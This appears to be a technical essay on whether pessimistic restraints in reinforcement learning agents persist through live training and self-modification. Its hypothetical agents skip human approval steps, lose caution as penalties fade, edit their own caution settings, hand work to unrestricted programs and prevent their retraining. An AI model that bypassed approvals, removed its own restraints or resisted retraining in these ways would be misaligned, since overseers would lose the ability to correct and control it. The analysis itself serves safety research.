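How strongly the 45 successes support safety depends on whether any harm would show up in the reward at once. If it would, they are evidence of safety, though not very strong, because after 45 harmless skips the designers can be 95 percent confident only that fewer than 6.4 percent of skips do harm.

If the harm takes a month to appear, a thousand agents can record 45 successes before anyone can notice it. The penalty falls, but only because the agent knows more about the immediate reward. Discounting makes this worse. With a discount factor of 0.99, an agent would skip every time even if it knew that skipping would end all reward after 210 tasks, because it values 0.80 per task until then slightly more than 0.70 per task forever.

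If the reward never reflects the harm, no number of trials will reveal it, and more data will only make the agent more certain that skipping scores well.

Designers could let a trial lower the penalty only after a waiting period and an audit. If auditors check one skip in 20, the agent needs about 900 skips for 45 to be audited. Any harm the auditors find counts against skipping. This ties the penalty to evidence about safety, but designers have to know which actions to audit and what harm to look for.

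### From recorded data to live training

Developers often train an agent on records first and then let it keep learning by acting, an approach called offline-to-online reinforcement learning. The usual reason, given in *Active Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning* (2026), is that the quality of the records limits what offline training can achieve.

Performance often drops sharply when live training begins. *Cal-QL* (Nakamoto, Zhai and colleagues, 2023) traced this drop in CQL to pessimism, which left its value estimates far below the true values after offline training. Suppose the approval agent values approved work at 0.30 when it is worth 0.70. If the agent skips approval once while exploring and earns 0.50, skipping looks better, so it switches to that worse option until it relearns what approved work is worth. Too much pessimism about familiar work can therefore cause a breach when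 training resumes.

Cal-QL sets a floor under the penalty. Where CQL pushes down the estimate $Q(s,a)$ for an action the policy would take, Cal-QL pushes down

$$\max\big\{Q(s,a),\,V^{\mu}(s)\big\},$$

where $V^{\mu}$ is the value of a reference policy, usually the behavior policy. Once an estimate falls below that value, the penalty stops lowering it. The table gives average scores out of 100 on 11 simulated robot tasks.

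| Method | Before live training | After |
|---|---|---|
| CQL, penalty kept | 42 | 71 |
| CQL, penalty dropped | 42 | 29 |
| Cal-QL | 44 | 90 |

Removing the penalty entirely did little harm in two medium-sized mazes, where the score still reached 98, but it lowered the score on one kitchen task from 71 to zero.

Cal-QL's floor also weakens restrictions. In the earlier example, CQL lowered the estimate for always skipping from 0.80 to 0.31. With the behavior policy as the reference, Cal-QL would stop lowering the estimate at about 0.70, the value of ordinary work. That leaves almost no margin between the two, so a few good results from skipping could change the agent's choice.

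Zhou, Peng and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Online Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tuning Need Not Retain Offline Data*, go further and discard both the records and the penalty. They found that pessimistic estimates for untested actions enter the learning targets and spread to new experience, much as overestimates do in ordinary Q-learning. To avoid this, they let the agent act for a warm-up period of 5,000 steps without changing its policy, then train it on that experience with an ordinary algorithm. A real robot arm improved from inserting a peg in 13 of 20 attempts to 20 of 20 after 18 minutes, including 11 minutes of warm-up. Learning was much slower when the researchers kept Cal-QL's penalty after the same warm-up. Their method still uses ten Q-functions to limit overestimation.

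*Critic-Free Pretraining for Efficient Online Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tuning* (2026) discards the old value estimates as well. Estimates learned offline stayed too low during live training, while a new Q-function became accurate faster. In a pessimistic agent, discarding the old estimates would remove the part of the system that makes it cautious.

### Fading the restraint on purpose

In *ANCHOR*, Cho, Im and colleagues (2026) found that a warm-up did not reliably prevent the early drop. They also found that removing CQL's penalty during live training gave equal or better final results on all four tasks they tried. Their method ties the agent to its pretrained policy with a KL penalty, which they steadily reduce to zero. It also keeps a small part of CQL's penalty. The method had the best average final success rate across six tasks.

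While the tie lasts, the ideal policy is

$$\pi_t(a\mid s)\;\propto\;\pi_{\text{off}}(a\mid s)\,e^{Q_t(s,a)/\beta_t},$$

where $\pi_{\text{off}}$ is the pretrained policy and $\beta_t$ is the strength of the tie. Suppose the pretrained agent skips approval once in 401 tasks, its estimate for skipping is 0.10 higher than for approval, and $\beta_t$ starts at 0.10.

| Progress through the fade | $\beta_t$ | Probability of skipping |
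|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.10 | 0.7% |
| 50% | 0.05 | 1.8% |
| 80% | 0.02 | 27% |
| 90% | 0.01 | 98% |

A developer who tested this agent halfway through would see almost no change. The remaining CQL penalty might narrow the 0.10 gap and delay the switch, but Cho and colleagues chose the penalty's size for performance and were not trying to enforce any restriction.

The best level of caution for performance depends on whether the task has changed. *Towards Optimism-Pessimism Trade-off in Model-based Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compared policies that maximize predicted reward with policies that avoid uncertainty. After offline training on four datasets of simulated robots, each policy trained live for 100,000 steps, either on the original task or on a version with stronger gravity, more friction and different reward weights.

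| Policy | Same task | Changed task |
|---|---|---|
| Pessimistic | 86.2 | 33.8 |
| Optimistic | 57.2 | 68.2 |

The paper's own method, HiP3, keeps a pool of policies with different degrees of caution and chooses among five of them at every step. Over 12 datasets, it averaged 88.6 on the original tasks and 77.3 on the changed ones, compared with 71.9 and 59.4 for MBPO, which learns from scratch. HiP3's performance still dropped early on. Across 24 runs, the median time to recover was 12,000 steps and the longest was 38,000. The paper suggests keeping the offline policy as a fallback.

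HiP3 selects a policy based on the reward observed in similar states, plus a bonus for uncertainty. If skipping approval earns more reward, the selector will come to favor a policy that skips it, even though a cautious one is still in the pool. The results on changed tasks also raise a safety concern, because optimism helped most where the old records were least informative about what might go wrong.

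### Language models

A language model in reinforcement learning produces many attempts at each task, and training makes the high-scoring attempts more likely. The model cannot learn from a solution it never produces, so it has to explore. If a model tries a certain workaround once in 5,000 attempts, a million attempts will include about 200 uses of it. If those uses score well, training makes the model use the workaround more often.

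A KL penalty limits this only while the reference model stays cautious. With a penalty strength of 0.05 and an advantage of 0.10 for the workaround, training raises the workaround's probability from 0.02 percent to about 0.15 percent. If developers then use each trained model as the reference for the next round, the probability passes 80 percent in the fifth round.

Exploration can also work directly against a penalty. If developers penalize prediction error, as Yu, Wu and Block did, and later add the usual exploration bonus for prediction error, they would reward what they previously penalized.

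It is unclear whether this would remove a language model's learned caution. The live-training results above come from robots, and many algorithms for language models don't use a Q-function, so the early drop seen in CQL may not occur. The studies of reward-model ensembles applied penalties during reinforcement learning but did not then continue training without them. A direct test would train a model with a penalty in an environment where it can bypass a check, continue training without the penalty, and count breaches at regular intervals. The test should include workarounds that never came up during the further training, because a model might learn to use one workaround and remain cautious about others.

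### Why developers might lower the penalty or keep it

Developers can measure the benefit of lowering the penalty almost immediately. In the approval example, skipping earns 0.80 per task instead of 0.70, a gain of about 14 percent. Customers who compare agents by how much work the agents finish would see that difference, and a developer who kept the penalty could lose business to one who lowered it.

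The incentive grows with the length of deployment, because an agent has more time to benefit from what it learns. Sentenac and colleagues propose an algorithm that makes the optimistic choice whenever it could get a bad result and still nearly match the reward of the policy that produced the records. One setting controls how much reward it may lose, and the best results came from values between 0.1 and 1. In the approval example, with a confidence parameter of 0.05, the algorithm skips approval on the first task if the expected total is at least 9 tasks at a setting of 1, or at least 84 at a setting of 0.1. Skipping approval makes sense if a bad result reduces the reward only a little, but the algorithm's limit on losses doesn't account for harm that the reward doesn't measure.

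Developers also may not pay for all the harm. If a breach does harm worth 1,000 in the same units as the reward, skipping is worthwhile only if fewer than one skip in 10,000 causes a breach. For a developer who bears a tenth of that harm, the threshold is one in 1,000. Legal liability and contracts that make the developer pay for breaches would bring the two thresholds closer.

Developers also have commercial reasons to keep some pessimism. The pessimistic policies did much better when the task stayed the same, and much of a company's work may closely resemble its records. A sudden drop in performance is also costly, and Cho and colleagues warn that in healthcare or robotics it could lead to harmful decisions. But these reasons apply mainly at the start of live training or on familiar work. They give a developer little reason to keep a penalty on a workaround that has a long record of high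 reward.

A developer who wants the restriction to last could let the general penalty fade but keep decisions about approval tied to the original policy, or prohibit skipping approval outright. In the example, the agent would then give up at most the 0.10 per task that skipping approval appears to earn, and it could still improve at everything else. The developer would also have to repeat the tests for breaches until training ends, because most of the change in the fading example came in the last half of the schedule.

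## Whether a capable agent would endorse its own pessimism

An agent that can examine or rewrite its own decision rule might conclude that it would do better without pessimism. Economists have made the strongest case for that conclusion, pointing out that max-min expected utility can make an agent abandon its own plans, refuse free information and accept trades that leave it worse off whatever happens.

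### How a max-min plan reverses

*Recursive Multiple-Priors* (Epstein and Schneider, 2002) illustrates the problem using Ellsberg's urn, which holds 90 balls, 30 of them red and the rest black or yellow. Suppose the agent is sure that between 15 and 45 are black, and that a winning bet pays $100. Before the draw, a bet on "black or yellow" has a known 0.67 probability of winning. The probability for "red or yellow" could be as low as 0.50, if 45 balls are black. A max-min agent compares worst cases, so it plans to bet on "black or yellow".

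Now someone draws a ball and tells the agent, before it bets, that the ball is not yellow. If $p$ is the share of black balls in the urn, each model in the agent's set gives

$$P(\text{red}\mid\text{not yellow}) = \frac{1/3}{1/3+p},$$

which runs from 0.40 to 0.67. The probability of black runs from 0.33 to 0.60. Red has the better worst case, so the agent drops its plan and bets on "red or yellow".

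The agent could have predicted that its preference would reverse. Both bets win if the ball is yellow, and if the agent learns that it isn't, it will prefer to bet on red. Yet before it learns anything, it prefers the bet on black or yellow. An urn with few black balls has many yellow ones, so the two colors hedge each other until the agent learns that the ball is not yellow.

A preference reversal can lead an agent to drop a restriction on its actions. Suppose a server has a red, black or yellow fault, with the same odds as the three colors. An approved repair fixes the black and yellow faults, and an unapproved shortcut fixes the red and yellow ones. The agent plans to use the approved repair. It then reads in a log that the fault is not yellow and switches to the shortcut, although the log contained nothing about approval.

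### Refused information and sure losses

If the agent has to hear the news before it bets, it will bet on "red or yellow", which it currently scores at 0.50. If it can bet without hearing the news, it scores its bet at 0.67. When utility is proportional to money, it would pay up to $16.67 either to avoid the news or to bind its later self to the original plan.

An agent that does not foresee its own switch can be led into a guaranteed loss. Suppose it holds a ticket for "red or yellow", and a trader offers to replace it with "black or yellow" for $10. The agent accepts, since the new ticket scores $16.67 higher. If the ball is not yellow, the trader offers to change the ticket back for $5. The agent accepts again, because red now scores $40 and black $33. It then has its original ticket and is $15 poorer. If the ball is yellow, both tickets pay the same, so the agent has lost the $10 it paid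 to swap.

Al-Najjar and Weinstein (2009), in *The ambiguity aversion literature*, argue that anyone who accepts Ellsberg's choices as rational must also accept aversion to information or sensitivity to sunk costs, which most economists would call irrational. They compare the wish to bind oneself with a smoker who throws away cigarettes. The smoker cannot reason away the craving, but Al-Najjar and Weinstein see ambiguity aversion as part of a model people build to help them decide, which they can change once they see that it makes them inconsistent. An AI agent with access to its own code could change such a model even more easily.

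The objection also matters for oversight. An agent that would accept a loss to avoid reading a diagnostic log is worse at its job, and one that restricts its own future choices is harder for others to redirect.

### Planning around one's later choices

Siniscalchi, in *Two out of three ain't bad*, replies that no principle of rationality requires every agent to be ashamed of these choices. An agent would like to combine three things: any attitude to ambiguity, plans that it keeps, and choices that depend only on what can still happen. It can have any two in full, but not all three. The replies to Al-Najjar and Weinstein differ over which one the agent gives up.

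Siniscalchi drops the requirement that an agent keep to its plans. Instead, the agent predicts what it will want later and picks the best plan among those it will actually carry out. Such an agent never falls for the trader's offers. It still declines the news about the yellow ball, which Siniscalchi attributes to a loss of control rather than a dislike of information. After hearing the news, the agent would make the later choice with different preferences from those it has now, and that loss of control outweighs the value of the information.

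One of Siniscalchi's examples separates the two effects. Suppose the agent can bet now, either on "red or yellow" or on black alone, or it can wait to hear whether the ball is yellow and then pick a color. Waiting lets it plan to bet on yellow if the ball is yellow and on black otherwise. That plan scores 0.67, compared with 0.50 for the best immediate bet. If the agent could commit to the plan, the news would be worth $16.67. But it knows that it will choose red if the ball is not yellow, so waiting also scores 0.50 and the news is worth nothing.

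An agent that plans this way always has a reason to look for ways to commit itself to a plan. A software agent could do so by editing the code that will make the later choice. It wants its later self to carry out the plan whose worst case looked best at the start, so the edit would not necessarily make the agent less pessimistic.

### Sets of priors that keep plans consistent

Epstein and Schneider keep the plans and restrict the agent's attitudes to ambiguity. They call a max-min agent consistent if it never prefers one plan now when it will prefer another whatever it learns next. They prove that the agent is consistent exactly when it updates each prior by Bayes' rule and its set of priors is "rectangular", meaning that the set contains every combination of a belief about the next piece of news and a belief about what follows from that news.

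In the urn, the probability of "not yellow" runs from 0.50 to 0.83, and the probability of red given "not yellow" runs from 0.40 to 0.67. A rectangular set has to allow both maximums at once:

$$P(\text{red}) = 0.83 \times 0.67 \approx 0.56.$$

That corresponds to 50 red balls, and the set also allows as few as 18. The agent knows that there are exactly 30, but it has to act as if it didn't in order to stick to its plans. "Black or yellow" now scores 0.44 and "red or yellow" still scores 0.50, so the agent prefers red at every stage. Its choices are consistent, but it no longer has the preference that ambiguity aversion was supposed to explain. In the server example, it takes the unapproved shortcut from the beginning.

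Epstein and Schneider conclude that consistency is problematic in some settings, including Ellsberg's urn. They see no problem where an agent naturally forms its beliefs one step ahead at a time. Pessimistic value iteration and most methods for robust Markov decision processes work this way. Agents that use these methods carry out the plans they make as long as the data stay the same, but achieving consistency this way makes them overly cautious, as in the earlier example of the two reviewers.

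Hill (2020), in *Dynamic consistency and ambiguity*, argues that the charge of inconsistency rests on a mistake about what the agent expects to learn. An agent's plan covers the news it foresees. If it foresees only news about yellow, then consistency requires a rectangular set and Ellsberg's preferences do not arise. An agent with those preferences must expect some other news, and switching does not break any plan it made. Hill also proves that a consistent agent refuses information only when accepting it would mean losing other information it expected to get.

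On this account, the agent avoids inconsistency by letting its beliefs about the world depend on which reports it has chosen to hear, even before they arrive. In Hill's example, an investor puts the chance that a drug performs normally at one third. After she agrees to receive a different report from the one she expected, her estimate becomes a range from 13 to 80 percent. Hill compares this to insurance, where the probability of damage can depend on whether the owner is insured. But insured owners may take less care, whereas agreeing to read a report has no effect on the drug.

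### Remembering what else could have happened

The remaining option is to let the agent's choices depend on possibilities that new evidence has ruled out. In the simplest version, the agent chooses a whole policy once, by its worst case, and then follows it. In the urn example, it would commit to "black or yellow" and keep to that bet even if red later looks better. But the agent has to work out in advance what to do after every possible history, and it cannot use anything it failed to foresee.

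Hanany and Klibanoff (2007), in *Updating preferences with multiple priors*, instead look for update rules that preserve the original plan. After hearing "not yellow", the agent could discard every model with fewer than 20 black balls. Red and black then both have a worst case of 0.40, so it has no reason to switch. But it discards those models only because of its original plan. If yellow had paid nothing on either bet, it would have planned to bet on red and kept all its models. Siniscalchi objects that such an agent can perceive different amounts of ambiguity after identical news. Al-Najjar and Weinstein's complaint about sunk costs also applies. In their example, a person can pay to raise the prize for yellow. If the ball is not yellow, the payment is lost, but whether the person made it can still determine how they bet.

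Infra-Bayesianism builds this dependence into the update itself. Diffractor and Vanessa (Alexander Appel and Vanessa Kosoy), in *Introduction To The Infra-Bayesianism Sequence*, require that if one way of continuing looks better after an update, the policy containing it must also have looked better from the start. To achieve this, the agent attaches two things to each model: a measure $m$, which holds the probabilities of what is still possible without scaling them up to 1, and a number $b$, the value it would have received if the evidence had been different. It scores an option by

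$$\min_{(m,b)}\big\{\mathbb{E}_m[u]+b\big\}.$$

After "not yellow", $m$ gives red 1/3 and black $p$. Both bets would have won on yellow, so $b$ is $2/3-p$. Red scores $1-p$, which is 0.50 at worst. Black scores $p + 2/3 - p$, which is 0.67 in every model. The agent keeps its plan. (Gilboa and Schmeidler published an equivalent rule in 1993, and infra-Bayesianism joins it to a theory of learning.)

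| Method | "Black or yellow" before the news | "Red or yellow" before the news | Black after the news | Red after the news |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Update each prior | 0.67 | 0.50 | 0.33 | 0.40 |
| Rectangular set | 0.44 | 0.50 | 0.33 | 0.40 |
| Discard some models | 0.67 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Infra-Bayesian update | 0.67 | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.50 |

If yellow had paid nothing, $b$ would be zero, black would score 0.17 and red 0.33, and the agent would choose red. So its choice between the two bets depends on what they pay for a yellow ball, even though it knows that yellow was not drawn. In the server example, it keeps to the approved repair partly because that repair would have fixed a fault the server does not have. Some people will find this as strange as refusing information, but it gives the agent no reason to bind its later self.

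Diffractor and Vanessa mainly wanted an agent that can learn even if none of its hypotheses describes the world exactly. An infra-Bayesian hypothesis can describe some regularities and leave everything else open. *Fundamentals of Infra-Bayesianism*, a newer introduction, also turns the sure-loss argument against Bayesians. Its opening part describes a thought experiment called "Dutch-booking Bayesians". A Dutch book is a set of bets that loses money whatever happens.

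An infra-Bayesian agent need not be cautious about untested actions. It can assign ordinary probabilities to several hypotheses and average their worst-case scores. A hypothesis that predicts ruin whatever the agent does then lowers every score equally, so it does not affect the agent's choice or cause the paralysis of Cohen and Hutter's agent. But if the hypothesis that skipping approval ends all reward has a probability of one in a million, it lowers the score for skipping by less than a millionth. In Cohen and Hutter's agent, the same hypothesis can rule out skipping as soon as it enters the set. Designers who want an infra-Bayesian agent to rule it out too have to include the disaster among the possibilities that the agent's main hypothesis leaves open.

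### Whether Cohen and Hutter's agent reverses its plans

At every step, Cohen and Hutter's agent rebuilds its set of top models and picks the policy with the highest worst-case value from then on. The definition doesn't require the new policy to be consistent with the old one.

A small example shows that the two can conflict. Suppose the agent has two models of the urn, with 15 and 45 black balls, gives each a weight of 0.5, and has $\beta = 0.8$. It considers both models, since neither weight exceeds 0.8, and plans to bet on "black or yellow". When it learns that the ball is not yellow, the weights change to 0.375 and 0.625. Both models stay in the set, and the agent switches to red. It does not anticipate this switch, because it scores each policy as though it would follow that policy from then on. It therefore would not pay to bind itself to its plan, but it would accept both of the trader's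 offers.

The agent's plans can also change because a model leaves the set. In the earlier example with four models, the agent at $\beta = 0.95$ considered models A and B and sought approval. If A predicted one observation a little more than twice as well as the others did, A's weight would rise above 0.95. The agent would then consider only A and skip approval, even if the observation was unrelated to approval.

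The theorem about unprecedented events still holds despite these reversals, because it covers the agent's whole lifetime regardless of what the agent planned earlier. If $\beta$ is high enough for the theorem to apply, the agent will probably not switch to a policy whose next action is a first breach, but it can still reverse its choice between actions that have precedents. Reversals should become rarer with experience, because the top models make increasingly similar predictions about whatever the agent keeps doing.

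### Pessimism as an ordinary prior

An agent that decided to obey all the axioms of expected utility would not have to give up cautious behavior. Suppose the problem is fixed, the agent has finitely many policies and may choose among them at random, and its set of priors $C$ is closed and contains all mixtures of its members. The minimax theorem, a standard result of game theory, then says that

$$\max_\pi\min_{P\in C}V^\pi_P \;=\; \min_{P\in C}\max_\pi V^\pi_P.$$

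Call this number $v$, and let $P^*$ be a prior that attains the minimum on the right. No policy has expected utility above $v$ under $P^*$. The max-min policy has expected utility of at least $v$ under every prior in the set, including $P^*$, so the max-min policy is optimal for an expected-utility maximizer who believes $P^*$.

Allowing the agent to choose at random is necessary. Suppose one of two reviewers is reliable and the agent does not know which. Sending work to the reliable reviewer earns 1, sending it to the other earns 0, and a slow third route always earns 0.4. A max-min agent that cannot randomize takes the slow route. No prior makes that the best choice, because one reviewer must be at least 50 percent likely to be the reliable one, which makes choosing that reviewer worth at least 0.5 in expectation. If the agent can randomize, it flips a fair coin to choose a reviewer and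 guarantees an expected value of 0.5, which is optimal when each reviewer is equally likely to be the reliable one.

In a fixed problem, an agent could choose its policy by max-min, adopt $P^*$ as its prior and act as an ordinary Bayesian from then on. Bayes' rule would keep its plans consistent, as long as the agent breaks ties in favor of the original policy. But one prior would not work for every problem, because $P^*$ depends on the payoffs. Preferring a bet on red to a bet on black fits a prior with at most 30 black balls, while preferring "black or yellow" to "red or yellow" fits one with at least 30. An agent that strictly prefers both, as most people do, needs two different priors for the same urn. If the agent later discovers a new action, it may also need a new $P^*$, but a Bayesian has no reason to replace a prior it believes with a more cautious one.

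### Calibration and the safety margin

An agent has good reason to correct its overestimates, whatever its goal, because it achieves less of that goal if it keeps choosing options that turn out worse than it estimated. This justifies calibrating its estimates so that they are right on average for the options it selects, but it doesn't justify lowering them further.

Suppose the approval agent has tried each of its ten workarounds once. As in the earlier example, it corrects the results by shrinking them toward the true average of 0.50 (with standard deviations of 0.2 between workarounds and 0.3 between single rewards). It also knows that approved work is worth 0.70. The correction removes the optimizer's curse, so an option with a corrected estimate of 0.75 is worth 0.75 on average.

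Even so, at least one corrected estimate will exceed 0.70 about 30 percent of the time, and the calibrated agent will then skip approval. If it also subtracts twice the typical error from every estimate, it will skip approval only about once in 130,000 such situations. The agent expects this extra margin to reduce its reward by about 0.014 per decision, or 2 percent. The designers may gladly accept that loss to prevent harm that the reward does not measure. But an agent that cares only about the reward gets no benefit from the margin, and a maximizer would drop it for any gain, however small.

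The agent might keep the margin for other reasons. It may expect people to shut it down if it becomes reckless, but that reason disappears whenever it expects nobody to notice. It may also be unsure what the designers want and treat the reward as evidence of their wishes. Avoiding harm that the reward doesn't measure then becomes part of its own goal, so it will not skip approval if it thinks such harm is likely or severe enough. This is a better reason because it also applies when nobody is watching. But an agent that averages over its uncertainty will still accept a small enough chance of harm in exchange for a gain.

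The margin is safest if the agent also uses worst cases to judge changes to itself. Replacing its decision rule means following a different policy from then on, and the max-min policy already has the highest worst-case score of any policy. An agent that compares whole policies this way cannot raise its worst-case score by switching to maximizing average reward, unless the switch brings some other benefit, such as faster computation. If the agent instead reasons about average reward and uses pessimism only to filter its final choice, the filter is a restriction like any other, which the agent could work around by removing it.

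### Whether altering itself is an untested action

If an agent has never changed its own decision rule, a pessimistic filter should give a low score to changing it, as it does to other untested actions. Cohen and Hutter's theorem supports this, because a program can recognize from the history that the agent has just rewritten its decision rule, as long as the rewriting is visible there. A sufficiently pessimistic agent will probably never be the first to cause that event, and will probably see no use in working toward it. This protection lasts only until the first alteration, since an agent that has removed its margin of pessimism no longer has it to prevent further changes.

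Whether the alteration counts as untested depends on how the agent describes it. An agent that writes software may have edited thousands of configuration files, and the number that sets its caution may be in one of them. As a single step, editing that number is as familiar as changing the list of reviewers in the earlier example. Developers also retrain agents routinely, so a change to the decision rule may have many precedents. "The agent made the change itself" would still be new, but it takes more bits to describe, so the agent needs more pessimism to avoid it. The agent can also hand its work to another program that has no margin, without changing its own code. If it often delegates tasks, this is familiar too.

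The same caution would discourage the agent from making changes its designers want, such as repairing a fault in its own code. The designers could make those changes themselves, since the theorem limits only what the agent does. But if one of the agent's top models predicts that retraining will end its reward, the agent may have a reason to prevent the retraining by familiar means, just as it had a reason to insure itself against a shutdown.

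The theorem is also weakest for agents that can edit their own code. In Cohen and Hutter's framework, the agent is outside the world it acts on, so no action can change how it will choose. An agent that can edit its own code is part of that world, so it cannot have the exact model that the theorem requires. *What is Inadequate about Bayesianism for AI Alignment* lists self-modifying agents among the cases in which the true environment lies outside the agent's hypotheses. An infra-Bayesian agent could leave the behavior of its edited self unspecified and assume the worst about it. That would deter the edit if the agent's hypotheses allow the edited self to do badly enough and the agent recognizes the edit as a change to itself.
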